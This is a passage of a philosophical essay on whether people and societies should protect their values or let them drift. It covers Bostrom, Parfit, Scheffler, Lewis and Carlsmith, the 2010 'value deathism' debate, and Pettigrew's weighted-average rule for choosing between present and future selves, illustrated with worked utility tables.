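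Bostrom lists four kinds of exception. First, an agent may gain by changing its goals if others can see what it wants. A trader whom nobody trusts might get better deals if he came to value keeping his word for its own sake and could prove it. Omohundro describes a harsher version, in which an agent acquires a desire for costly revenge and reveals it to deter attackers. Second, an agent may change its goals because other people have preferences about them, as when a man takes up his wife's religion to please her. Third, an agent may itself want to have certain goals, such as those of a compassionate person. Fourth, if a goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect what the agent does, the agent may do better to delete it.

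In each case, the agent has reason to change because the change serves their present goals. The trader wants money, and becoming honest is his way of getting it. These exceptions narrow the argument's conclusion, but whether a change is justified still depends on the agent's present goals.

People seem much more relaxed about their values than this. Bostrom suggests that they often don't know exactly what their final goals are and want their beliefs about them to improve. But he admits that people also change the goals themselves. Someone who doesn't even like children may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child in a way they don't yet. Perhaps they already want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake, or they want to be a parent and accept the new values that come with the role. Either explanation would make the parent's case one of the exceptions.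 But the parent may instead think that their present values don't have the authority to decide the matter.

### What the argument assumes

Suppose the nurse rates two futures, one in which she goes on putting her family first and one in which she comes to put independence first. These invented utilities show how she would rate them by each set of values:

| | She keeps her present values | Her values change |
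|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present values | 10 | 4 |
| Judged by the values she would have abroad | 3 | 9 |

By her present values, she should avoid the change, because 10 is higher than 4. If she goes abroad, the same argument will give her a reason to protect her new values, because 9 is higher than 3. Each set of values ranks the future in which she holds it higher, so the argument can't show which set she should use to compare the futures.

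She could use the top row because those are the values she has when she must act, as Parfit recommends. But then her present values get their authority from Parfit's present-aim theory, and the argument about goals only adds what follows from that theory. The argument shows neither that her present values determine what is good for her nor which outcome is better overall.

A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, defends the missing premise by arguing that an agent's values matter more to it than anyone else's do simply because they are its own. This is a stronger reason to resist a stranger's values than to resist one's own later ones. If the nurse goes abroad, her love of independence will be hers just as her love of her family is now. The premise applies more easily to remote descendants, whose values will never be ours.

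The ratings in the table also depend on what the nurse values now. If she cares a great deal about letting her later self decide how to live, she might rate a future with changed values at 12 instead of 4, and the argument would then imply that she should allow the change.

### Attachment to what already exists

Another reason for protecting values comes from what it means to value something. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from merely believing that it is valuable. Most people believe that many friendships between strangers are valuable, but they value their own. They would be distressed if a friend came to harm, and they think they have reasons to help that friend which don't apply to other, equally deserving people. Scheffler thinks there is almost a conceptual connection between valuing something and wanting it to last. It would be odd for someone to say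 that they valued an heirloom but didn't mind if it was thrown away.

G. A. Cohen defended a related bias in favour of existing valuable things. Suppose a town could either add a garden worth 5 units without demolishing anything, or demolish an old library worth 5 to make room for a concert hall worth 10. Either way the town gains 5 units of value, so a utilitarian who cares only about the total would be indifferent. Cohen thought we have some reason to keep the library even if its replacement would be more valuable. He argued that people value particular valuable things, as well as the amount of value in the world.

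Scheffler adds that attachment requires acquaintance. People can't be attached to friends they haven't met or to unwritten novels as they are to the ones they know. He concludes that equal attachment to present and future things is impossible, so it can't be a more rational alternative. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks temporal neutrality rules out special concern for what already exists. It also breaks the symmetry in the nurse's table. While she is deciding, she already has a bond with her brothers that she can sustain or neglect, but she doesn't yet love living independently abroad.

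But wanting a thing to last is different from wanting to go on valuing it. A man who loves an old theatre wants it to survive. If he knew the city would look after it well, he could lose interest in it without anything happening that he now wants to prevent. The nurse's bond with her brothers is different because her love for them is part of the bond. She can't preserve it by arranging for someone else to love them. The argument from attachment is therefore stronger for friendships, loyalties and shared ways of life than for a taste in buildings.

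It doesn't protect the present values permanently, though. After ten years abroad, the nurse will have friends and habits there, and the same disposition to preserve what she values will make her want to keep them. Scheffler also allows that stronger reasons can outweigh those that come from attachment. A landowner's affection for a feudal way of life wouldn't justify keeping his tenants in it.

The attachment may also be to humanity as a whole. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and Johann Frick as philosophers who regard humanity itself as a suitable thing to conserve. Scheffler similarly thinks that attachment to humanity gives people reason to care whether later generations survive and flourish. He argues that because people are always inventing new ways to live, conserving humanity means keeping this unpredictable activity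 going. A person could therefore have conservative reasons for letting their descendants' values change.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves objected in a review that much of Scheffler's account describes how people care about the future without showing that they ought to. The objection is a problem if Scheffler wants to persuade someone who doesn't care, but it matters less to someone who already has the attachment and wonders whether to resist losing it.

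### The dispute over "value deathism"

An exchange in 2010 set the wish to preserve values against a willingness to let them change. The Singularity Institute, a research group, had warned that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity unless its designers could prove it safe. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) agreed that the argument for this warning made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them. One was that human values are fragile. Goertzel doubted this because human values have always been changing and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside technology.

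Robin Hanson replied in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expected competition to produce creatures with different values from ours who would behave in ways we dislike, but he saw little point in trying to coordinate to prevent this any time soon. He thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors', and that attempting a world government to stop it would be riskier than letting it happen.

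Vladimir Nesov called this attitude "value deathism", after "deathism", a hostile name for the view that death is acceptable or even desirable. Nesov thought that people talk themselves into deathism because they believe they can't avoid death. In the same way, he argued, people who think value change is unavoidable persuade themselves that it is all right. Whether we can prevent something doesn't settle whether it would be bad.

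Nesov added that the loss is the same whether values change quickly or slowly. If our values vanished overnight, most people would be alarmed, but if they faded over a thousand years, the change would look like ordinary history. Either way, he said, nobody would be using our present values to shape the future, which would be far worse than it could have been.

One critic answered that the future would be worse by our values and better by the new ones, so Nesov couldn't just call it worse. Nesov's defenders replied that he was using only our values, to compare a future in which our descendants share them with one in which they don't, rather than comparing the two sets of values. This makes his argument consistent, but it returns us to the top row of the nurse's table. His conclusion follows if present values have authority over which future is better, and he gave no further argument that they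 do.

Another critic said that her present values included a wish for those values to change in response to events. She wanted people who had seen the future to make the decisions about it, even if she couldn't be one of them. Nesov's view could accommodate this, because he had allowed that a future arranged according to present values might contain people whose preferences changed freely, if present values favoured that.

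Nesov's warning about rationalisation is useful, but his label doesn't fit Hanson well. Hanson admits a loss when he writes "if not ideal", and he objects to what it would take to prevent it. Goertzel, by contrast, doubted that much would be lost.

### Three ways to tolerate drift

People who are willing to let values drift may think that drift is harmless, or value openness to change, or consider prevention too costly.

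Someone who thinks drift is harmless expects the new values to produce a future that is still good by present standards. In the nurse's table, they would replace the 4 with something close to 10. Whether they are right depends partly on how abstractly people describe what they value. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson describes increasingly abstract values. A music lover might not mind if a particular song disappears, as long as people still like hip hop. They might not mind losing hip hop if people still like music, or even losing music if people still enjoy something complex and difficult that allows for skill and expression. Hanson said he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop.

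The AI researcher Katja Grace answered Hanson that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. That seems right. A woman who loves her grandmother's lullabies isn't mistaken to want those songs to survive, rather than music in general. But Grace's answer doesn't resolve Hanson's difficulty for people who can't tell how abstract their own values are, because they can make almost any drift look harmless by describing their values abstractly enough.

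People can value openness without expecting to like the result. They think it is good for later people to work out their own way of living, much as a father may be glad that his daughter chose her own career even though he had hoped for a different one. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes aiming for a future that is great "on its own terms". A critic objected that human values wouldn't all converge if people reflected on them. If so, many futures would be great on their own terms, and the aim wouldn't tell us which to choose. It could even include a world where everyone had taken Bricker's complacency pill, since they would be delighted with whatever they had. Anyone who values openness therefore has to say which changes it covers.

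Hanson's main reason in 2010 was cost, and simple figures show how it works. Suppose that, by present standards, a future with drifting values is worth 20. An attempt to prevent drift would produce a future worth 100 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. With a probability *p* of success:

Expected value of prevention = *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 100*p*

The expected value of prevention is greater than 20 only if *p*, the chance of success, is greater than 0.2. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected value is 10, so people who want to protect their values should let them drift.

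The threshold depends on how bad failure would be. A world government might fail by becoming a tyranny, which could be worse than having no future at all. If failure is worth −50, prevention needs about a 47 per cent chance of success. If failure only leaves people with the drift they would have had anyway, it is worth 20, the same as not trying, and any chance of success justifies the attempt as long as trying has no other downside.

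Preventing drift might also do harm, even if it worked. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson feared that a civilisation determined to limit change would have to keep its descendants from settling other stars, where nobody could control them, and would slowly decay. He preferred a future in which humanity spreads widely and its descendants become very strange. If successful prevention led to a stagnant future worth only 15, even certain success would be worse than drift.

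All these figures come from present values. Someone who tolerates drift because preventing it would require too much sacrifice can agree completely with Nesov about which future would be best. Their tolerance should end if prevention becomes easy. The nurse might refuse to give up a good salary to protect her attachment to her family, but that is no reason not to phone her brothers every Sunday.

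### Past changes that people now welcome

Several people in these debates used history to argue for tolerating changes in values. Few people today wish their ancestors had preserved their views on slavery or the status of women. Hanson told Grace that our ancestors took a risk in allowing us to exist, and suggested that we should take the same risk with our descendants.

But we judge those changes by the values that won, just as people do when they approve of past changes in themselves. If the abolitionists had lost, we might now be just as grateful for that.

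A better version of the argument depends on what the ancestors would have said. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that most people from the ancient world would come to approve of ours once they got over the shock. He thought they would like the long lives and good houses and, on reflection, accept the end of slavery. Hanson replied with a list of things they might hate: we no longer worship their gods or defer to our elders, we care more about romance and less about family duty, and we treat nature as something to command. Mowshowitz suggested that much ancient worship was a practical bargain, which people would drop once they saw they no longer needed it.

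If he is right about that worship, giving it up was a change of means, like the student's decision after she read the dropout figures. One of Nesov's critics gave a similar example. Many of our ancestors condemned lending money at interest, but they might have changed their minds if they had seen how useful loans are in a modern economy. Cases like these support tolerating changes that come from better information, but not tolerating drift, because the ancestors would have approved of the change by their original values once they knew the facts.

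It is hard to know how many past changes were like this. Hanson thought that arguments seldom change people's values and that people mostly go along with the world around them. Some rulers have also encouraged their subjects to glorify war for the rulers' own purposes. Even if we are pleased with some values that took hold this way, that isn't evidence that the process was reliable.

### Leaving room to learn

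People may also tolerate change because they expect to learn. A civilisation that fixed its values today would keep any mistakes in them. A realist could see these as mistakes about what is valuable. A subjectivist could think people have misunderstood what they care about, or don't yet know what they would care about after more experience.

A commenter in *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong discussion about whether AI systems should succeed humanity, imagined someone who expects to live with AI systems for fifty years, without being tricked or becoming addicted, and then to prefer one as their descendant over biological children. This person also thinks their later view will be right, so the commenter asked why they shouldn't adopt it now. On Parfit's account of predicted changes of mind, they have in effect already adopted it. People who don't yet know what they will learn can only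 keep their options open.

Hanson doubted that people could do this learning in advance. He said that computer designers in 1960 could have spent twenty years thinking about what computers ought to be like before building any more, but he thought they would have learned little, because they had to build computers to find out what they were good for. The comparison is fair for practical questions, but less clearly so for values. Designers can usually agree that something went wrong when a computer crashes, but people who come to love a way of life that their grandparents would have hated may disagree about whether anyone has learned anything.

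The prospect of learning counts against fixing values permanently, but it can also count against letting them drift. A society that drifted into contempt for evidence, or into worship of a leader nobody may question, would learn less than one that had protected its habits of argument. Someone who wants humanity to learn therefore has reason to protect the values that make learning possible and to worry less about changes in the rest.

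### Lewis on ruling posterity

Even if a generation could easily preserve its values, it might have no right to impose them on everyone who comes later. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made a famous argument of this kind in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined an age that could use eugenics and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Lewis argued that this progress, often described as humanity's growing power over nature, would give some people power over others. Later generations might inherit wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who would have already decided how the machines would be used. A few hundred planners in the ruling generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, might control billions of people.

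Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would differ from them in two ways. First, earlier educators had little success, and he was thankful that real mothers and real children had ignored the schemes of Plato and Locke. The second difference mattered more to him. Traditional teachers thought that they and their pupils were subject to the same moral law, which he called the Tao, and they passed on what they had received, as old birds teach young ones to fly. The Conditioners would stand outside that law and decide which values to produce, as a poultry-keeper decides what to do with his birds.

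Lewis then asked how the Conditioners could choose. They couldn't rely on a sense of duty, because they would have to decide whether people should go on having one. He thought it would be absurd to use one of the things they were comparing as the standard of comparison. With nothing else to guide them, they would act on their strongest impulses, which would depend on their heredity, their digestion and the weather. Nature would then control the Conditioners, and through them everyone else.

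Lewis denied that the planners' present values could have any authority once the planners saw those values as things they could alter at will. This is the strongest challenge so far to the instrumental argument, because it applies to the top row of the table as well as the bottom one.

In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that even if we would be tyrants without an objective moral law, that wouldn't show that there is one. He also argues that, by Lewis's standard, ordinary parents, friends and artists would be tyrants as well as Lewis's Conditioners. Lewis discussed a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If there is no Tao, whatever the father teaches will come from his own will. He can't avoid this by respecting his son's values, because a small child has no settled values. Carlsmith compares children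 to a mixture of clay and finished person, and thinks that adults remain partly clay.

Carlsmith also answers the claim that planners would have no way to choose. Suppose they could make themselves love cruelty instead of joy. They can refuse because they don't want a world full of cruelty and without much joy. Lewis would object that their love of joy is acting as a judge in its own trial. Carlsmith replies that people have to be both judge and defendant, and that they can do this without confusion as long as they don't imagine that someone else is giving the verdict. This seems a good answer to Lewis's claim that nothing but impulse would be left, but it doesn't show that later people have any reason to accept the verdict.

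### Whether shaping future values is tyranny

Carlsmith therefore needs another way to separate acceptable influence from tyranny. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. A bystander can divert it to a button that will create Bob instead, who loves joy and beauty and would be very glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is quite different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain to make her more like Bob, because Alice would object to the alteration but never exists if the bystander creates Bob. Following Parfit, Carlsmith thinks influence on distant generations mostly determines who will exist. Deborah's choice about when to conceive was a small example.

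Carlsmith also denies that Bob would be less free because someone chose his values. Suppose Bob's creator made him because they expected him to use a powerful machine to make joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes about what to do with the machine, and nobody is threatening him. He chooses joy because he loves it. All our values have causes, and Carlsmith sees no reason why a cause that involves someone's intentions should take away more freedom than one that doesn't. He is defending compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it.

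These replies weaken Lewis's charge of slavery, but they don't remove the worry about power. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself who are loyal to his regime. The copies would be glad to exist, and by Carlsmith's account they could be as free as Bob, yet the dictator would still have done something terrible. Part of the wrong may be that he leaves no room for anyone unlike him and no prospect that the future will correct his mistakes. Carlsmith wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its future, and wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

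Carlsmith is stricter about changing people who already exist. He thinks someone may shoot a Nazi with a dart that will permanently make him kind if that is the only way to stop him from killing five children. The attempted murder justifies this, and the Nazi's different values alone would not. Carlsmith thinks it would be wrong to fire the same dart at a peaceful woman who collects boxes of paperclips in her backyard. In his view, this holds even if there is an objective moral law, because having the correct values wouldn't entitle anyone to force them into other people's heads.

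Hanson objected on grounds of fairness, asking why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we want to choose for ourselves. But they will make that choice using values they already have, and if we decide not to influence those values, something else will.

Carlsmith argues that if we leave the future to nature, later values will be shaped by chance, natural selection and whoever hasn't stepped back. Those other people are agents like us, with no better claim to be in charge. Nature can't dominate anyone as a dictator can, but smallpox and dementia are natural too, and Carlsmith doesn't think nature deserves our automatic trust. This is a serious problem for the idea that drift is the fair option. Still, a future shaped by many parents, teachers, rivals and accidents is harder for anyone to rule, which gives people who fear tyranny some reason to prefer it to a single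 plan.

### Whether the old must make way

For most of history, death has forced people to give up control. In 2024 the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that fears of an AI catastrophe grew out of a movement that hoped to abolish death. Earlier generations, on this account, accepted that they would die and leave the world to children and students whom they couldn't control. People who want their own generation to live for ever would "strangle posterity" and stop human values from changing as they always have.

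McKenzie (2024), in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible*, argues that earlier generations didn't all accept death as the end, since many cultures have believed in life after death and some people have hoped for physical immortality. He adds that people change their minds while they are alive, as many did about gay marriage and civil rights. Older people may do so less often, but McKenzie thinks this is partly because their brains become less adaptable, and that medicine may learn to treat the decline. He also rejects any comparison between leaving the world to our children and letting AI systems replace humanity, and thinks earlier generations would have fought against such a replacement.

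The point about the afterlife does little to weaken Nostalgebraist's argument, since people who expected to go to heaven still expected to leave their farms to their heirs. McKenzie's point about changing one's mind is better because it shows that values can change without anyone dying, though it doesn't show how much more slowly they would change if nobody died. His readers disagreed about this. One argued that people with centuries ahead of them would have more reason to explore new ideas, because they would have longer to benefit from them. Another pointed out that old companies become cautious even though they have no ageing brains, perhaps because they have more to lose.

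Neither writer needs to settle that question to decide whether living longer would wrong posterity. A 300-year-old woman who held no office and owned little property would hardly be ruling anyone, even if she never changed her mind. By contrast, Parfit's young Russian signed a document that would bind a man who no longer shared his ideals, and Lewis's Conditioners would still determine how people lived long after the Conditioners had died.

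## 2019: Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future values

Parfit's young Russian gave his older self no say over the estate, but Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people making a choice should take account of the selves who will live with it, and sometimes of their earlier selves too. He treats a person as a group whose members take turns being in charge. The self in charge decides for the whole group and should use a weighted average of the members' values. The book is about how to choose rationally, so it concerns authority over what a person should do.

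His main example is Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer for her local council. At present she values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. Conservation would leave her some room for self-direction, but police work would leave very little, and with her present values she would find it frustrating. However, people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and Aneri expects that police training would make her value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. These invented utilities fit the story:

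| | Police work | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present values | 4 | 10 |
| Judged by the values she would later have in that job | 11 | 10 |

### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

One solution is to deny that Aneri's values would really change, much as Stigler and Becker did with changes of taste. Pettigrew thinks this works for some cases. Suppose he prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and on Monday a friend offers to bring him a tub on Friday. He should ask for chocolate, because he values the pleasure of eating all week and only the flavour that provides it changes.

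To apply this to Aneri, we need something she would value throughout, and the best candidate is getting whatever she endorses at the time. She should then join the police, because 11 is more than 10. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri would have to take the job even if it changed her drastically, as long as it satisfied her new values slightly better. He also describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but sees little value in a half-written one. She knows that writers tend to stop caring about this achievement once they have it. If she writes the book, she will never have what she wants while she still wants it, but it would hardly be irrational for her to start.

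A second solution is to defer to the values a person would like to have. Giang cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about fun. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and her company would probably shift his values towards hers, so he should see more of her. This doesn't help Aneri if her wishes about her values would change along with her values. Pettigrew also sees no reason why such wishes should always prevail. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to love Handel or by dropping the wish. In a 2021 review of the book, Strohmaier thought this solution deserved more than three pages. That seems fair, since people often form such wishes by thinking about their values, but may have acquired the values without thinking about them.

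The third solution, a form of realism, holds that there is one true utility function and that people's values reflect their beliefs about it. Pettigrew illustrates it with Effie, a twenty-year-old deciding whether to join the army. She thinks civilian life is worth 5, and that an army career is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1. She expects to be 90 per cent sure of one value or the other by the time she is thirty.

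Value of an army career if she comes to admire it = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

Value of an army career if she comes to dislike it = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

Effie thinks both changes are equally likely. The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, which is what she now thinks an army career is worth. Her present estimate already takes account of her possible later ones, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

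Pettigrew accepts this kind of reasoning for beliefs, because everyone's beliefs aim at the truth. If one member of a group listens to the others and then decides for them all using her own best estimate of the facts, she treats nobody unfairly, but the others can complain if she uses only her own values. He agrees that some things are objectively better than others, as a scratched finger is better than the end of the world. But this solution also needs an objective fact about exactly how much better studying physics is than playing in a band, which he finds implausible.

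### The rule applied to Aneri

Under Pettigrew's own rule, each possible outcome contains a series of selves, and each self assigns a utility to the outcome it lives in. Aneri gives each self a weight, and the weights within an outcome add up to 1.

Value of an outcome = sum, over the selves in it, of each self's weight × the utility that self gives the outcome

If she is unsure which outcome an option will produce, she calculates its expected utility from these values and her present probabilities. She has to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of her selves cares about, because a cruder description can change the answer. This is hard to do when she doesn't yet know what her later selves will care about.

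Suppose for now that Aneri gives no weight to her past selves. She gives her later self a weight of *b* and her present self the rest.

Value of police work = (1 − *b*) × 4 + *b* × 11 = 4 + 7*b*

Value of conservation = (1 − *b*) × 10 + *b* × 10 = 10

Police work scores higher only if 4 + 7*b* is more than 10, so *b* must be more than 6/7. Aneri should therefore join the police only if she gives her later self more than six times as much weight as her present self. In Pettigrew's own figures, police work gets 3 by her present values and 10 by her later ones, and conservation gets 5 throughout, so a weight above 2/7 for her later self is enough. He also supposes that as a police officer she would give conservation only 1, but this rating doesn't count, because she never becomes a police officer if she chooses conservation.

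Several earlier views correspond to particular choices of weights. If Aneri gives all the weight to her present self, she chooses as Parfit's present-aim theory recommends, at least if she now cares only about how well each job fits her present values. If she weights her selves by how long they last, she uses something close to Bricker's lifetime average.

### The argument for averaging

If the selves instead voted by ranking the options, a slight preference would count as much as a desperate one, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a self prefers one job to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy three modest conditions together. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does, that no individual always gets their way, and that how the group ranks two options depends only on how its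 members rank those two. Pettigrew points out that averages of utilities can satisfy versions of all three, provided that nobody has all the weight and the weights don't depend on the utilities.

His main argument for averaging is that a group's compromise should be no further from its members' values than necessary. Three friends are choosing between the cinema and darts. Omar gives them utilities of 3 and 6, Pepijn 8 and 9, and Quentin 6 and 3. Group utilities of 6 and 1 can't be the right compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' utilities. On a graph, the friends' utilities form the corners of a triangle, and the weighted averages are exactly the points on or inside it. A point outside the triangle can always be moved closer to all three corners, but moving a point that is on or inside it always takes it further from at least one.

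The proof relies on measuring the distance between people's values in a straight line, as we would on paper. Pettigrew defends this measure with five conditions. One is that two people who disagree about which option is better are further apart than two who agree, even when the individual numbers differ by similar amounts.

This is a good argument against compromises outside the triangle, but it doesn't show that Aneri should compromise. The corners of the triangle are weighted averages too, so she could give all the weight to her present self. Pettigrew rejects this separately, because it would make her present self a tyrant who let her values change only when that served the values she already had. A defender of the present-aim theory would see nothing wrong with that. The case for compromise therefore depends on whether her selves are enough like the members of a group to have claims on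 one another.

### Putting different selves on a common scale

The calculation for Aneri assumes that a utility of 11 for the police officer means slightly more than a utility of 10 for Aneri now. But utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all of a self's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves temperatures unchanged. If we double the officer's scale, her 11 becomes 22.

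Value of police work = (1 − *b*) × 4 + *b* × 22 = 4 + 18*b*

Police work now scores higher than conservation if *b* is more than 1/3, whereas before *b* had to be more than 6/7. If Aneri weighted her two selves equally, she should choose conservation on the first scale and police work on the second, though nothing about her feelings had changed. Conservation stays at 10 because in that job she would keep both her present values and the scale that goes with them.

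The result also depends on where the zero point of the officer's utility scale is set. Adding 7 to all her utilities would turn her 11 into 18 and lower the threshold to 3/7. In a group with a fixed membership, adding the same amount to all of one member's utilities would raise every option equally and leave the ranking unchanged. But the officer exists in only one of Aneri's two outcomes, so the extra 7 raises only the score for police work.

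Pettigrew considers several ways to fix a common scale. One is to give everyone's worst possible outcome 0 and their best 1. But Michael could then make his lemon ice cream more valuable just by imagining worse tortures. In another method, from the economist John Harsanyi, Aneri judges whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or her later self in another. To do this she would have to imagine her later self's point of view, which Paul had argued people can't do for transformative choices.

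A third method, which the philosopher Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories, is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Aneri might suggest eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla, since joining the police wouldn't change her taste in ice cream. But a complete outcome also includes her career, and as an officer she would value every outcome that includes a police career more than she does now.

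Pettigrew's own method compares differences in value. Suppose Aneri has joined the police and remembers how she felt before. She might judge that her valuation of police work has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between police work and conservation. That gap was 6 on her old scale, so police work has gone from 4 to 10. A second comparison of this kind, about some other outcome, would determine the rest of her scale as an officer.

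This is more plausible than expecting her to measure the intensity of her desires directly. But the officer would make these comparisons from memory, and Aneri has to choose before she becomes an officer. She could ask serving officers who once had her doubts, though they may misremember how strong those doubts were. A small mistake could easily matter in a choice as close as hers.

### Debts to past selves

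So far Aneri has given her past selves no weight. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought this was right in general, because it would be strange to base a decision now on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has recently lost interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her earlier selves spent long hours studying and practising when they would have liked to see their friends, and she would not have the university place without their work.

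Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother has just died. The grandmother worked long hours in a hard job to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later put her own painting and country walks on hold to teach Roshni. Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but knows that her grandmother wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for her to let that wish decide the matter. Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from someone's sacrifice have a duty to give that person's preferences some weight, and that the same duty holds between the selves of one person. The duty is stronger if the sacrifice was large, and weaker if the person who benefited could not have refused.

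The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had objected to similar principles on the grounds that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that a duty can exist even if nobody has the right to enforce it. He also wants to prevent people from creating debts by doing unwanted favours, so when people give something up to get what they want later, he counts it as an investment rather than a sacrifice. Roshni has a duty to her grandmother if her grandmother taught her so that she would be free to choose university, but not if her grandmother taught her in order to get her to go.

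By that test, Blandine probably owes her earlier selves very little. They practised because they wanted her to become a musician. To conclude that she has a duty to them, Pettigrew has to suppose that they worked to give her a good choice of careers. Few people who abandon an ambition after years of work had been working mainly to keep their options open. Parfit's donor, who gave money for fifty years to save Venice, wasn't trying to benefit his later self. Blandine may still choose to give her old ambition some weight, but in most cases like hers the principle doesn't require it.

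Someone whose values seem to have changed may only be tempted to act against them, in which case their past and present values don't conflict. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has prided himself on facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill probably still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them, much as a dieter who reaches for the chocolates still cares about his health. If so, Bill's present values alone are reason enough for him not to call the priest. Brenda is moved by a Michelangelo sculpture in the Vatican and converts, then is fatally injured in an accident on the way home. She may call a priest because her values really have changed.

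### Closeness to later selves

Pettigrew thinks people may give more weight to the selves they are most closely connected to. He takes the idea from Parfit, who used it to explain why people care less about the distant future. Someone may prefer a piece of chocolate today to two pieces in a week. If they valued every piece equally and were only allowing for the risk of dying first, they would have to think they had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week. A better explanation is that they feel closer to the self who will eat the chocolate today. Selves that are near in time usually share more memories, beliefs and hopes, and may also share more values.

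This lets Aneri answer the first solution that Pettigrew rejected. The more police work would change her, the less closely connected she would be to the officer she would become, and the less weight she would have to give that officer's satisfaction. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires equal weights either, because they could alienate people from their own decisions.

If the weights depend on shared values, however, they depend on the utilities that Aneri is averaging. Averaging then loses one of its attractions, because her ranking of two jobs could change when her selves come to disagree about something else, such as religion. Pettigrew can accept this, since his main argument for averaging doesn't require fixed weights. But weighting by closeness also makes the rule more conservative, because it favours selves that resemble Aneri's present self.

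### Whether selves are like separate people

In his later essay for Open for Debate, Pettigrew says the idea of a person as a collection of selves has a long history, citing Hume and, on some interpretations, the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self. But one can accept that people change a great deal and still doubt that their past and future selves have claims on them the way other people do.

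Roshni's grandmother valued education until she died, whereas Blandine herself gave up on music. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its values for as long as it existed, and that people who have changed a lot often say they used to be a different person. But Brink had argued that it is the whole person who acts, makes sacrifices and receives the benefits. If he is right, Blandine gave up those evenings herself, so any debt she owes is to herself, and people can usually release themselves from such debts.

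Another difficulty concerns later selves. Pettigrew imagines a kidnapper who lets the members of a group make decisions only one at a time, in turn. Whoever is in charge should clearly consider the others. This is a good model for choices that affect someone who will exist anyway. For example, Pettigrew's character Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. If he buys the ticket and lives that long, his ninety-year-old self will have to decide what to do with it.

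But the police officer will exist only if Aneri joins the police. If she chooses conservation, there will be no officer to complain of being ignored. So the duty to treat existing members of the group fairly can't explain why the officer's 11 should count as a reason to bring her into existence. Pettigrew could say instead that an outcome is better if the people in it are pleased with it, but someone could accept that without thinking of a person as a group.

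### Changing weights and exploitation

Pettigrew's rule allows people to change their weights as they go through life. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that weighting selves by closeness makes people exploitable. Suppose someone is due to receive four pieces of chocolate on Thursday. On Monday she gives Thursday's self a weight of 0.5 and Friday's self 0.45. (These weights compare the value of chocolate on different days, so they needn't add up to 1.) She therefore agrees to swap the four pieces for five on Friday, because the five are worth 2.25 to her (5 × 0.45) and the four are worth only 2 (4 × 0.5). By Thursday she gives Thursday's self a weight of 1 and Friday's self 0.5. She then swaps Friday's five pieces, which are worth 2.5 to her, for three that day, which are worth 3. She ends up with three pieces on Thursday and none on Friday, when she could have had four on Thursday.

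Economists have long known that discounting reliably avoids this only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion for each day of delay and that proportion never changes. Closeness between selves is unlikely to decline so regularly. Pettigrew accepts that people who weight their selves by closeness will typically be exploitable, but he denies that this makes them irrational.

The comparison with a group gives him some support. One government may pay to start building a railway and the next may pay to cancel it, even though neither has misjudged how to pursue its own aims. But the self in charge is supposed to decide for the whole group, and a group that keeps paying to reverse its decisions serves its members badly. The woman with the chocolate could also protect herself without changing her weights. If she can predict on Monday what she will do on Thursday, she will see that the first swap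 leads to three pieces and turn it down.

### Who sets the weights

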